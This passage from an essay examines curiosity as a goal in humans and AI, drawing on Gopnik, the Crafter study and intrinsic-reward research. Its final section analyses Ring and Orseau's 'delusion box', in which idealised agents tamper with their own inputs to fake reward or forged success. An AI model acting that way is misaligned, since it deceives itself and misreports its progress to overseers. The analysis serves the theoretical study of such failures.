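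Lidayan and colleagues then looked for what successful players had in common by calculating three quantities from each player's record. Entropy is higher when a player reaches a wider variety of situations. Information gain is higher when a player tries actions they have rarely tried in that situation before. Empowerment is higher when different actions have different and predictable effects, so it measures control. Among adults, players with more achievements scored higher on all three. Among children, they scored higher on entropy and empowerment but not on information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the children tried as many things as adults but had a poorer sense of what was likely to work.

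The result for information gain changed between versions of the research. An early workshop paper, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported that all three quantities tracked human progress. The preprint by Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, which also studied 24 adults and 26 children, found no such link between information gain and progress.

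| Did it go up with progress? | Entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, all players | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 preprint, all players | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2026 article, adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2026 article, children | Yes | No | Yes |

Entropy and empowerment are more stable, but these are correlations in a small sample, and they may partly result from how Lidayan and colleagues defined a player's situation. Their definition included what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe put the player in a new situation and raised entropy, whatever the player's motive. The correlations fit the idea that people explore to gain variety and control, but they would also be likely if people explored for some other reason and gained both along the way.

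The study is also an imperfect test of Gopnik's theory. She thinks the greatest difference is between adults and children under about five, but the younger children in the study found the game too difficult, and the analysis left out everyone under eight. The adults' lead therefore doesn't refute her, but it does suggest that exploring a complicated place well takes knowledge and persistence, which adults have more of.

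### Broad exploration and focused curiosity

Gopnik's evidence is mostly about broad exploration, which she contrasts with the thinking that long research requires. *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* describes childhood as a time of wide search "before the requirements of focused, goal-directed planning set in". The schoolteacher, who is curious about a single question, plans her visits to archives, ignores distractions and puts up with long stretches of boredom. Gopnik lists these as abilities that help adults to exploit rather than explore.

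The contrast is sharper in *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, a column for psychologists in which Gopnik writes that for children "something interesting always beats out something important". If that were true of the schoolteacher, she would have left the poem for the next interesting manuscript in the box. We therefore can't learn much about whether her persistence is a separate kind of intelligence from evidence that four-year-olds are good at learning odd rules about machines.

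Gopnik recognises that adults need both wit and judgement to make discoveries. She borrows the distinction from John Locke: wit produces many ideas, and judgement picks out the good ones. Children have plenty of wit but less judgement. For example, they are better than adults at imagining new uses for a tool, but worse at making a useful new tool. She also says that running a physics experiment takes a great deal of focus, and that she wouldn't want a head of department to be wildly creative all the time.

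Some of Gopnik's evidence does concern attention to one thing. If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, a baby of two or three months will try different ways of kicking to see what happens, smiling as it does so. Children also seem to prefer a machine that is surprising in a systematic way to one that behaves at random or does only what they expect. These are probably episodes of specific curiosity, though far shorter than twenty years spent on a poem. They still make the picture of childhood as random bouncing seem too simple, and Gopnik herself says that young children explore in "systematic and rational ways".

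In the Crafter study, Lidayan and colleagues recorded what some players said to themselves and used a language model to pick out goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", and questions, such as "where is stone?" Children stated goals in 21% of their remarks, about twice as often as adults. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often also made more progress (a correlation of 0.80). The share of their remarks that were questions was not significantly correlated with progress.

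If asking a question aloud is a sign of curiosity about something in particular, it is surprising that goals predicted success but questions didn't. With only ten children, though, two or three unusual ones could produce the whole pattern. And as Lidayan and colleagues point out, children who were keener on exploring may have been more likely to announce what they were doing. The finding is still a reason to doubt that exploration and goals are opposites, since a child with no set objective may explore by inventing a series of small ones.

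Focused curiosity seems to be a mixture of exploration and exploitation. The schoolteacher explores in that she wants to find something out, but she does it with the planning and concentration that Gopnik assigns to exploitation. Her openness probably mattered most at moments such as when she noticed an odd word in a manuscript she had requested for another reason. Gopnik mentions some evidence that laboratories that follow up unexpected results do better in the long run than those that stick to their plans. Following up such a result requires the openness to take it seriously and then the focus to work on it for a year.

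### One policy can explore and exploit

Even if children explore and adults exploit, they may be using the same abilities. Gopnik describes a gambling problem in which a learner knows that one lever pays out half the time and has never tried a second lever. To put figures on the untried lever, suppose there is a one in three chance that it always pays 1 point, and otherwise it never pays. The best choice depends on how many pulls are left.

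| Pulls left | Expected points from the known lever | Expected points from trying the new lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

With ten pulls left, the new lever offers a one in three chance of 10 points. If it fails, the learner has wasted one pull and can expect 4.5 points from the other nine. Trying the new lever therefore earns an average of 10/3 + (2/3 × 4.5), or 6.33 points. With a single pull left, she can't use anything she finds out, so she should take the lever she knows.

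The learner always chooses whatever gives the highest expected total reward, though she would look bold when young and cautious when old. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI explores and exploits by the same rule, with no separate faculty for either.

A recent experiment at MIT shows one practical system both exploring without assigned tasks and working on assigned ones. According to Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, AI agents with no assigned tasks invented games, built temples and drew mandalas. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Дослідники виявили, що коли в ШІ агентів немає нагальної роботи*, gives more detail. The researchers left 13 agents, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. Six of them discovered that letting go of a block in mid-jump threw it further, which the researchers hadn't intended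 to allow. Afterwards the researchers set tasks, such as getting as many objects as possible to the top of the highest rock. The agents that had explored usually beat identical agents that had never been on the island.

The same model did both the playing and the work, and playing made it better at the work. The set-up did much to encourage humanlike behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would start exploring on its own. Gopnik told Carroll that language models aren't going out into the world and doing experiments, a claim this experiment makes out of date. As late as July 2026, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) still presented children as able to do things that AI can't. A language model in a suitable world can experiment and use what it finds, though AI may still be unable to learn as much as children do from very little data.

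Gopnik has a good reply to the argument from a single policy. The lever problem has an exact solution because it is tiny. In realistic surroundings, nobody can calculate the best balance of exploring and exploiting, so brains must use rough methods, and a method that helps with one may hinder the other. A real brain may therefore need several abilities even if an ideal agent might manage with one. She cites evidence that people give a wider range of answers on tests of creative thinking when researchers interfere with the prefrontal areas, which help control attention and impulses.

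But a trade-off isn't enough to establish separate abilities either, because a single ability can have settings that exclude each other. Gopnik's favourite comparison is simulated annealing, a single procedure in which only the temperature changes. Taken literally, it describes one kind of search at different settings. The prefrontal evidence could also fit a single ability, if less control always meant a wider search and less effective action. To show that there are two abilities, we would want to find an injury or a kind of training that changes how well people explore without affecting anything else.

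### An ability or a motive

Curiosity might instead be a motive that determines what a person applies their abilities to. Lidayan and colleagues trained all the reward-driven Crafter programs with the same learning method and changed only what earned them a reward. The programs rewarded for novelty explored better than those rewarded for variety on every measure but one. This difference came from what they were rewarded for, as we would expect if curiosity is a motive.

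Gopnik's own proposal for improving AI also treats curiosity as a change in the learner's goal. She told Carroll that the most promising idea is to keep reinforcement learning but reward the system for finding out something new, whereas earlier systems got points for winning.

Research on personality gives some idea of how closely curiosity and intelligence are related in people. Psychologists have mostly measured openness to experience, a broad trait that covers intellectual interests but also imagination and a taste for art, so it is only a rough stand-in for curiosity. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* reports three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, with correlations of 0.33, 0.30 and 0.25 between openness and intelligence. *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence* notes that correlations between personality and intelligence rarely exceed 0.20, and that the meta-analysis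 that found 0.33 for openness found less than 0.10 for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

A correlation of 0.33 between intelligence and openness means that one accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. If both follow a bell curve, someone of above-average intelligence has roughly a 61% chance of being above average in openness, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The link seems to lie mainly in the part of openness closest to curiosity. According to *How Cognitive Ability Shapes Personality Differentiation in Real Job Candidates*, a recent meta-analysis found that cognitive ability is linked more strongly to intellectual interests, creativity and unconventionality than to openness to emotion and beauty.

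Curiosity isn't the same as intelligence, since many people are high in one but not the other. We would expect a modest correlation between them whether curiosity were a motive or a separate ability. The way psychologists measure the two traits weakly favours the view that curiosity is a motive. People taking intelligence tests are told to do their best, while people filling in openness questionnaires report what they enjoy and usually do.

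The positive correlation is also compatible with Gopnik's trade-offs between exploring and exploiting, though it doesn't support them. Good typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than bad ones, even though any typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. In the same way, clever people might be better at both exploring and exploiting, even if each of them has to do less of one to do more of the other.

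Wanting to know something is different from being good at finding it out. Suppose the schoolteacher has a neighbour who is just as eager to know who wrote the poem but lacks her skill, and reads through the archive in alphabetical order. Suppose too that a university hires a researcher who has that skill but no interest in the poem, and who finds the decisive clue in a week. The skill is the ability to choose the right place to look, and Gopnik says that nobody yet understands how scientists or children decide which experiment to try.

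Some writers on intelligence would include motives anyway. David Wechsler, whose name is on some of the best-known IQ tests, proposed adding "non-intellective traits" to such tests. According to *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, he thought they might improve predictions of how people do in real life. Cyril Burt disagreed and wanted to exclude a child's zeal and interest from the measurement. Wechsler's reason is practical, and it would also justify counting stamina.

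Gopnik's best reply is that children have a capacity for learning that adults have partly lost, so the two differ in more than what they want. Infants can learn to distinguish the sounds of any language, while adults often can't hear some of those distinctions, however much they want to. Older monkeys' brains adapt to a pattern of sounds or touches only when the pattern matters to their goals, while young monkeys learn it regardless.

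This is good evidence that childhood involves a distinctive way of learning. But these examples show plasticity, the brain's readiness to change with experience, and a young monkey can have that without being curious about the pattern. Gopnik's "explore" intelligence combines plasticity, wide search and a strong wish to find things out. It may be reasonable to call the whole combination a kind of intelligence, but curiosity, defined as a motivation, is the part that looks least like an ability.

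### Curiosity's benefits without the drive

Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, argues that a mind could learn a lot about the world without being curious in the way humans are. It would still have to do many of the things that curiosity makes people do, such as noticing when something surprised it and focusing on the surprise until it had an explanation. But it could do these things because it had worked out that knowledge would help it reach its goals, without caring about knowledge for its own sake.

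The learner with the levers, for example, tries the new lever because she has time to profit from it, and she would do so even if she found it dull. Similarly, the Crafter programs that earned rewards for achievements had no reward for novelty, yet they outdid the novelty-seeking programs on most measures. However, the researchers guided them by rewarding each step along the way. Most of the world offers no such guidance, and curiosity is supposed to be useful in that situation.

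One answer to Soares is that his argument assumes a mind that can already plan well. A system first has to become a good planner, and a drive to explore may be an effective way to do that because it lets the system keep learning without external rewards. This fits Gopnik's account of childhood. A baby kicks to move a mobile even though she can't reason that understanding mobiles will be useful one day.

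Defenders of Soares's view can reply that machines needn't start from scratch. A kitten has to play at hunting because nobody can copy a grown cat's skills into its brain, but engineers can copy a trained program into any number of robots. Still, somebody has to acquire the skills first. Gopnik makes this point about language models with the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add all the real ingredients. The models learned from what curious people had found out and written down. Copying can remove the need for each individual to explore, as long as exploration happens somewhere and the world doesn't change too much in the meantime.

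An incurious planner has more trouble with information whose use it can't foresee. It can put a value on trying the new lever because it knows what the lever might do, but the schoolteacher couldn't have put a value on learning a dead dialect's spelling before she knew the spelling would date the poem. Gopnik reports that children are better than adults at noticing and remembering details irrelevant to the task at hand. Some of those details turn out to matter later, and a planner might overlook them.

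The planner could learn from that mistake. If it found that apparently useless facts had often turned out to be useful, it could set aside a tenth of its time to look into whatever surprised it. An observer would then have trouble telling it from a curious person. The two would differ only when the planner became convinced that an answer had no further use. It would then stop looking, whereas the schoolteacher is still looking even though she has known for years that her answer will change only a few footnotes.

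## Whether curiosity is itself a goal

The schoolteacher keeps looking because she wants to know who wrote the poem, and wanting to know something sounds like having a goal. If all curiosity is like this, a curious system pursues knowledge and is not an example of intelligence without goals. Defenders of the goal-based view could then add knowledge to the list of things agents try to get, along with food, money and points in a game. Whether they are right depends partly on what happens in a curious creature's mind and partly on what an engineer has to build into a machine to make it curious.

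### A desire, a question or an urge to investigate

Philosophers have traditionally analysed curiosity as a desire to know. Peter Carruthers, in *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, takes this to mean that a curious creature's desire involves the idea of knowing or learning something. Curiosity would then be a clear case of a held goal, because the creature would have in mind the state it was trying to reach.

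Carruthers thinks that defining curiosity as a desire to know requires too much of animals, because they could be curious only if they could think about their own knowledge. Researchers dispute whether even monkeys can do this, yet many animals behave as if they are curious. Young rats in an unfamiliar maze run up and down the corridors, sniffing in the corners, and form a map as they go. Pigeons and monkeys will give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't influence it. Bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they start to forage.

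Other philosophers, including Dennis Whitcomb and Jane Friedman, hold that the content of curiosity is a question. A chimpanzee who hears one male threaten another may be in a state with the content "who will win?", and that state makes her look up and watch. To be in it, she needs some idea of "who" and of winning, but not of knowledge.

Carruthers used to defend the question view and now finds several faults in it. Even "who", "where" and "when" are fairly general ideas to credit to a bee. Simple questions also tend to be either answered or unanswered, while a rat's interest in a maze fades gradually. If the rat's question were "what is near here?", a single landmark would answer it. A defender can say that the rat has a more specific question, perhaps what the main landmarks are in enough detail to find its way about, but that is a complicated thought for a rat. Finally, someone who meets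 a bear may be both curious about what it will do and afraid of it. To weigh curiosity against fear, she needs some sense of how good it would be to find out, and this brings back the idea of learning, which the question view was meant to avoid.

Carruthers's own account of curiosity involves neither a question nor the idea of knowledge. When an animal fails to recognise something, a signal of ignorance in its brain sets off impulses to attend to the thing, approach it, sniff it or handle it. The animal finds the prospect of doing so attractive. Learning something is rewarding, and it weakens both the signal and the impulse. Human curiosity about the origin of the universe grows out of the same process, because people come to value whatever has led to rewarding discoveries before. Children, for example, learn to ask questions because asking gets answers.

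This account makes it easiest to say that animals, possibly even insects, are curious. It also seems to help people who want to explain curiosity without goals. Carruthers compares curiosity to hunger. Hunger functions to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal may aim only to eat the thing in front of it. Similarly, a curious rat may aim only to sniff the corner, and knowledge would then be only an attributed goal.

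But a system can hold a goal without having any idea of it. We can say that AlphaZero holds the goal of winning without showing that it has a concept of victory. On Carruthers's account, learning guides an animal's investigations much as winning guides AlphaZero's play, because the animal repeats the actions that reduced its ignorance and comes to find them attractive in advance. Some impulses may be attractive from birth, before they have taught the animal anything, and those are closer to reflexes. With that exception, the curious creature pursues knowledge, or the answer to a question, on all three accounts.

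### Rewarding surprise

Engineers have to be more exact, because a program needs a definite quantity to maximise. They call it an intrinsic reward if the program works it out for itself instead of receiving it from a game or a task. The simplest kind pays the program for being wrong about what happens next:

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is what the program observes now, aₜ is the action it takes, and φ(xₜ₊₁) is a summary of what it observes next. The reward is the surprisal of that summary, the same quantity that log loss averages. A language model in pretraining learns to minimize surprisal. A curious program of this kind also trains a predictor to minimize it, but chooses actions whose results the predictor will predict poorly.

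In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained programs in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, using the squared error of the programs' predictions as the reward and never giving them the score. One version still scored higher than a program acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as more of them disappear, so the program collected points as a by-product of seeking prediction errors.

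The *Breakout* program's held goal was to be surprised, though a spectator would suppose that it was trying to score, and that attributed goal predicts its behaviour well. Burda and colleagues suggest that the two goals coincided because game designers are good at leading players from one interesting thing to the next. In games where the goals differed, a curious program could score lower than one that acted at random.

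### The coin and the noisy television

Surprise and learning are different. Suppose, for example, that a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Before the first toss, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which it is. Tails would prove that the coin is fair and remove all the uncertainty. Heads would raise the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, leaving 0.918 bits of uncertainty.

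Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty:

IG = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is entropy, as before. The probability of heads is 3/4, since a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time. The expected uncertainty after the toss is therefore 3/4 × 0.918 + 1/4 × 0, or 0.69 bits, and the expected information gain is 1 − 0.69, or 0.31 bits.

Compare the coin with a screen of 100 dots, each turning black or white at random many times a second. Suppose the observer already knows the dots are random.

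| | Expected surprisal (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First toss of the coin | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Next toss after ten heads in a row | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Next toss after a tail | 1 | 0 |
| Next picture on the random screen | 100 | 0 |

In the third row, a tail has come up, so the observer knows that the coin is fair and has nothing left to learn about it. Yet each toss is now harder to predict than the first one was. A program rewarded for surprise would keep tossing the coin, but would switch to the screen immediately if it could.

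Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because the usual example is a television showing static. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the program an action that changed what was on the screen. According to Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever*, Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said the thought experiment gave them the idea of letting the program flip through channels. The program could then create surprises without getting further through the maze, which is the weakness the researchers wanted to demonstrate.

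A second 2018 paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues), lists four reasons why a prediction may fail. The program may have seen too few similar cases, which is the only one of the four that is a good reason to explore. Otherwise, the outcome may be random, the predictor may be too simple or lack information it needs, or its training may have gone wrong.

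They solved this by changing what the program has to predict. A neural network with fixed random settings turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The same picture always gives the same list, so the second network can learn it, and its error falls as the program sees more pictures of that kind. Without access to the score, a program using this method consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game most earlier programs had failed at.

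Another proposal, from *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), was to judge an observation's novelty by how many steps separate it from earlier ones. When an agent fires a gun at a wall, the picture changes, but the new view is only one step from the old one, so the agent gets no reward for novelty.

### Rewarding progress

A more direct answer is to reward the program for getting better at predicting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed measures of this kind in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and others later developed them. The reward is learning progress:

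r = (expected error before the last update) − (error now)

If an update reduces a program's error on one part of a maze from 5 to 3, the program gets a reward of 2. If its error on static stays at 20, it gets no reward. It also gets none for a part of the maze it has already mastered, so it stops seeking out both what it knows and what it can't learn.

For years this took too much computation to calculate on a large scale. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found a method that needs less, in which a second network learns how large the predictor's errors were before the predictor was last updated. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. One of their tests used a simulated car that had to explore a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

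| What earned the reward | Share explored without noise | Share explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The method based on prediction error almost stopped working when noise was available. The method based on learning progress was affected least, though four of its six rivals explored more than it did in the version without noise. Its lead over disagreement is small compared with the variation between runs, and there were only five runs.

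The noisy television has since become a standard test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards improvement in prediction and tests this on a grid where half the squares always show the same pattern and the other half show a new random one each time. *CIG* (2026) rewards a form of information gain and lets the program itself trigger the noise. In one puzzle, pressing the centre button changes the colours unpredictably but reveals nothing about the solution.

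Rewarding learning progress has a drawback for long research. It rewards only improvement that the program can already measure, and some subjects show no sign of progress for a long time. The schoolteacher spent months unable to read the handwriting at all, and a program rewarded each week for its progress would have moved to another part of the archive.

### Rewarding control

The last of the common measures is empowerment, which successful players in the Crafter study tended to have more of. Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it later observes:

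E = max I(A; O)

A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation that follows, and I is the number of bits each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. Someone who can lay a coin down with either side up has 1 bit of empowerment over which side shows, while someone who can only toss a fair coin has none. Neither needs to learn anything, so empowerment measures how many options an agent has, not how much it is learning.

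Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compared these rewards in one imaginary environment. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. The agent must choose one of two permanent modes when it starts the machine. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

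Viteri and colleagues worked out what a perfect maximiser of each reward would do, so their results don't depend on how well a program learns. If earlier rewards count for more than later ones, an agent rewarded for surprise plays, because the colours are random. An agent rewarded for empowerment also plays, because it can control the digits. By playing, both give up the only chance to find out whether the alarm will ever ring. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the machine instead.

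Even information gain can fail if the agent counts all rewards equally for ever. The agent then expects to gain 2 bits in total whichever mode it chooses, because merely listening will make it more and more certain about the alarm. It therefore has no reason to inspect, even though no finite period of silence can rule out a later alarm. However, Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are only finitely many possibilities and the agent gives each some initial probability, total information gain always increases when exploration strictly improves.

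Small changes in the reward formula can also make an agent prefer to learn less. Suppose an agent can learn four independent yes-or-no facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. But if the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities change at each step, the first option earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent will choose never to learn the fourth fact. "Pursuing knowledge" therefore isn't a definite goal until someone specifies how to measure knowledge.

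### Agents that seek only knowledge

Most of these programs add an intrinsic reward for curiosity to a reward from the task. Laurent Orseau asked what would happen if an agent cared only about learning. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) begins with the objection that AIXI isn't fully autonomous, because a teacher has to define its tasks by supplying rewards. The journal version, which has the same title, adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

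A knowledge-seeking agent weighs up possible environments and plans ahead as AIXI does, but in place of reward it uses a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to what the agent experiences. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, sets out three versions:

| Agent | Value of an observation e |
|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) |
| Shannon | −log ξ(e) |
| Kullback–Leibler | H(beliefs before e) − H(beliefs after e) |

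Here ξ(e) is the probability the agent assigned to e, averaged over all the environments it considers possible. The Square and Shannon agents, which come from Orseau's original work, look for observations they thought unlikely. This works well in a world without chance, because an agent that knew which world it was in would predict everything correctly. When an agent fails to predict an observation, it must therefore learn something about which world it is in.

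An observation can also be unlikely because the world itself is random. The Square and Shannon agents can't tell the two causes apart. When Aslanides put them in a small simulated maze with a source of noise, they stayed with the noise instead of exploring.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the Kullback–Leibler agent to deal with this. It values information gain, and it ignores noise because of how it updates its beliefs. After an observation, the agent adjusts the weight of each possible environment ν as follows:

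new weight = old weight × ν(e) / ξ(e)

ν(e) is the probability that this environment gave to the observation. If every environment still under consideration gives a dot on the screen the same chance of being black, then ν(e) equals ξ(e) for all of them. Every weight is multiplied by 1, the agent's beliefs stay the same, and the information gain is zero. An agent that doesn't yet know the screen is random will watch it for a while, but only until it finds out. In Aslanides's maze the Kullback–Leibler agent explored normally. Orseau and colleagues also prove that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes.

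These agents seem to be the purest case of curiosity yet described, and they are completely goal-directed. Aslanides notes that they remove the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, since they only explore. One could equally say that they only exploit, because their utility comes from finding things out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions. Orseau's first agents are a special case, in which curiosity has the same mathematical role that reward had.

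Orseau's complaint about AIXI still has some merit. In Legg and Hutter's framework the environment supplies the reward, and it responds only to what the agent does. Information gain also depends on what the agent believes, so if two agents take the same action and see the same result, one may learn something and the other nothing. An examiner can reward correct answers, or actions that usually lead to learning, but can't reward learning itself without inspecting the agent's beliefs. Curiosity is therefore a held goal, and a test goal can only approximate it.

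### Information and preferred outcomes in one sum

Most people want to know things and want other things as well. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with others, treats these as parts of one calculation. It gives each plan a score:

score = expected information gain + expected log preference

The theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so that an agent gives a high probability to the outcomes it wants. (Its supporters usually reverse the signs and say that the agent minimises "expected free energy".)

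Gopnik's choice between two restaurants shows how the sum works. Suppose the old favourite always serves a good meal, and the new place is equally likely to be always good or always bad. One visit to the new place would show which it is, so the visit offers 1 bit of information. A relaxed diner gives good meals a preference of 0.7 and bad ones 0.3, while a fussy diner gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Old favourite | New restaurant |
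|---|---|---|
| Relaxed diner | 0 − 0.51 = −0.51 | 1 − 1.13 = −0.13 |
| Fussy diner | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 |

The figures after the minus signs come from the logarithms of the preferences. For the relaxed diner, a good meal counts −0.51 and a bad one −1.74, and the new restaurant gets the average of the two, −1.13. Each diner chooses the restaurant with the higher score, so the relaxed diner tries the new one and the fussy diner stays with the old one. After the visit, the relaxed diner has nothing more to learn about the new restaurant and judges it only on its food.

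If a diner had no preference between good and bad meals, only the information term could affect the choice, and the diner would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent. The information term can also be useful on its own. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) studies how to estimate it as an intrinsic reward for reinforcement learning.

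Active inference makes it natural to think of knowledge as one good among others, because a certain number of bits of information can offset a certain risk of a bad dinner. This doesn't prove that people think this way. A theorist can usually find preferences that fit whatever a diner does, so the theory needs independent evidence of those preferences before it can explain a choice.

### What sort of goal knowledge is

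One objection to calling curiosity a goal is that it specifies no particular state of the world. A thermostat acts to bring about a set temperature, and a chess program acts to reach certain positions on the board. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its beliefs match the world, so it would succeed equally well whether a coin was fair or two-headed, provided it knew which.

This difference is real, but it is a difference between kinds of goal. An agent can aim at a state within itself, as when someone takes up running to get fit. Knowing which coin is in your hand is also a state you can be in or not, and you can act to bring it about and others can check whether you have. Curious people do have to change the world to learn what they want to know, if only by tossing the coin or ordering a manuscript.

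A better objection is that satisfying curiosity changes what will satisfy it next, so nobody could list in advance what a curious agent will want. The first toss of the coin is worth 0.31 bits and a toss after a tail is worth nothing, although the action is the same. In Burda and colleagues' programs, too, the rewards keep shifting as novel things become familiar.

The formula for information gain stays the same even as its targets change, just as the rule behind hunger stays the same even though hunger changes after a meal. A knowledge-seeking agent keeps producing new aims, such as reaching the next room or testing the next coin, but all of them serve one final goal that it never reconsiders. It is therefore not an example of the kind of system Weinbaum and Veitas describe, whose values themselves take shape over time.

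This leaves the goal-based view in a fairly strong position. On any of these accounts, curiosity involves pursuing something, and treating knowledge as the goal leads to predictions that could be wrong, such as that a curious agent will lose interest in static. Curiosity also shows that an intelligent system needn't get its goals from a teacher or aim at anything beyond its own understanding. That answers Rao's complaint about people who see thinking only as a tool, because the goal is now part of the thinking. It gives much less support to the view that intelligence can do without held goals altogether, for which Hawkins's map or the oracle is a better example than a curious child.

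### Curiosity with an end point

Focused curiosity fits the goal-based view more easily than broad curiosity does. The schoolteacher can say that she will have succeeded when she knows who wrote the poem, and she could stop then. Broad curiosity has no such stopping point. Aslanides explains that even an ideal knowledge-seeking agent may never become certain which world it is in, because what it has seen so far can't rule out some theories. One example is the theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

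In the formula, a broadly curious agent's uncertainty covers everything, while a focused agent's covers a single question. Suppose the schoolteacher has four equally likely candidates for the author, so she needs 2 bits of information to identify the right one. A letter that rules out two of them is worth 1 bit to her. A chronicle in the same box might teach her a great deal about medieval sheep farming, but by this measure it is worth nothing if it has no bearing on who the author is.

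That gives her curiosity the form of an ordinary goal, with a target and a way to measure how far she is from it. It also protects her from noise and distraction better than seeking novelty would. But the formula needs a list of candidates, and the right name may have been missing from hers for much of the search. Her most important discovery could make her add a fifth candidate, which would count as a loss because it increases her uncertainty. It might still lead to a net gain over the whole search, as long as she plans far enough ahead.

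The end point may also be unreachable. If the only manuscript that named the author burned centuries ago, she is like the agent listening for the alarm. Each archive she searches without success makes it less likely that the answer survives, but no number of failed searches can prove that it is lost.

A definite end point explains what she is pursuing only after she has chosen her question. The poem was one of many things she didn't know, and the formula for a single question doesn't explain why she picked it. Broad curiosity may have led her to it, through years of reading whatever looked interesting. If so, the part of her curiosity that looks most like an ordinary goal depends on a part that had no particular end point.

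## How curious behaviour differs from survival-directed behaviour

The schoolteacher's curiosity seems different from the things people do to stay alive, such as finding food and avoiding traffic, because her life doesn't depend on the answer to her question. But an animal that only wanted to survive would also have good reasons to explore, because it needs to know where the food and the dangers are. To tell the two motives apart, we need situations in which learning and surviving require different actions.

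In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau constructed idealised agents by taking the design of AIXI and varying what the agent values. A reward-seeker values the reward it receives. A goal-seeker values observing that it has reached a set goal, and values this less the longer it takes. A prediction-seeker values guessing its next observation correctly. A knowledge-seeker, which Orseau had proposed, values observations that rule out theories of the world.

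### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau then gave each agent a delusion box, a mechanism that lets it change its inputs before they reach it. On every turn, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box, and the box applies the program to whatever the world sends back. They think an intelligent agent would probably find something like this in real life, since it would have a good deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own sensors.

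The reward-seeker can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 on every turn. At first it isn't sure that the box exists, so it has to compare two bets. Let P be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent would earn without using it. The agent will use the box once:

P × 1 > P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The left side is the least it can expect from using the box, with nothing at all if the box turns out not to exist. The right side is the most it can expect from ignoring the box. It earns r if there is a box, and Ring and Orseau generously assume that it earns the full 1 if there isn't. The inequality simplifies to:

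P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent will switch to using the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists if r is 0.5, or 91% sure if r is 0.9. An agent that expected to earn 0.5 whether or not the box existed would switch by the time it was 50% sure.

The goal-seeker is more easily drawn to using the box. Suppose its goal is to observe a manuscript page that names the author of a certain poem, and each turn of delay halves the value of success. If an honest search would take ten turns and the box could produce a convincing page in three, the agent will use the box to fool itself once P, the chance that this would work, exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128 (about 0.8%).

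The prediction-seeker programs the box to show it something completely predictable, such as the same picture for ever. After that it makes no more wrong predictions, but it also never observes the world again.

Only the knowledge-seeker doesn't settle into the box. It wrote the program, so it already knows what the box will show, and a forged page can't rule out any theory about who wrote the poem. It may try the box to find out how it works, but then it has to turn back to the world to learn anything more. (The box has to follow the agent's program for this argument to work. As Aslanides's experiments showed, a source of random noise can still trap this early kind of knowledge-seeker.)

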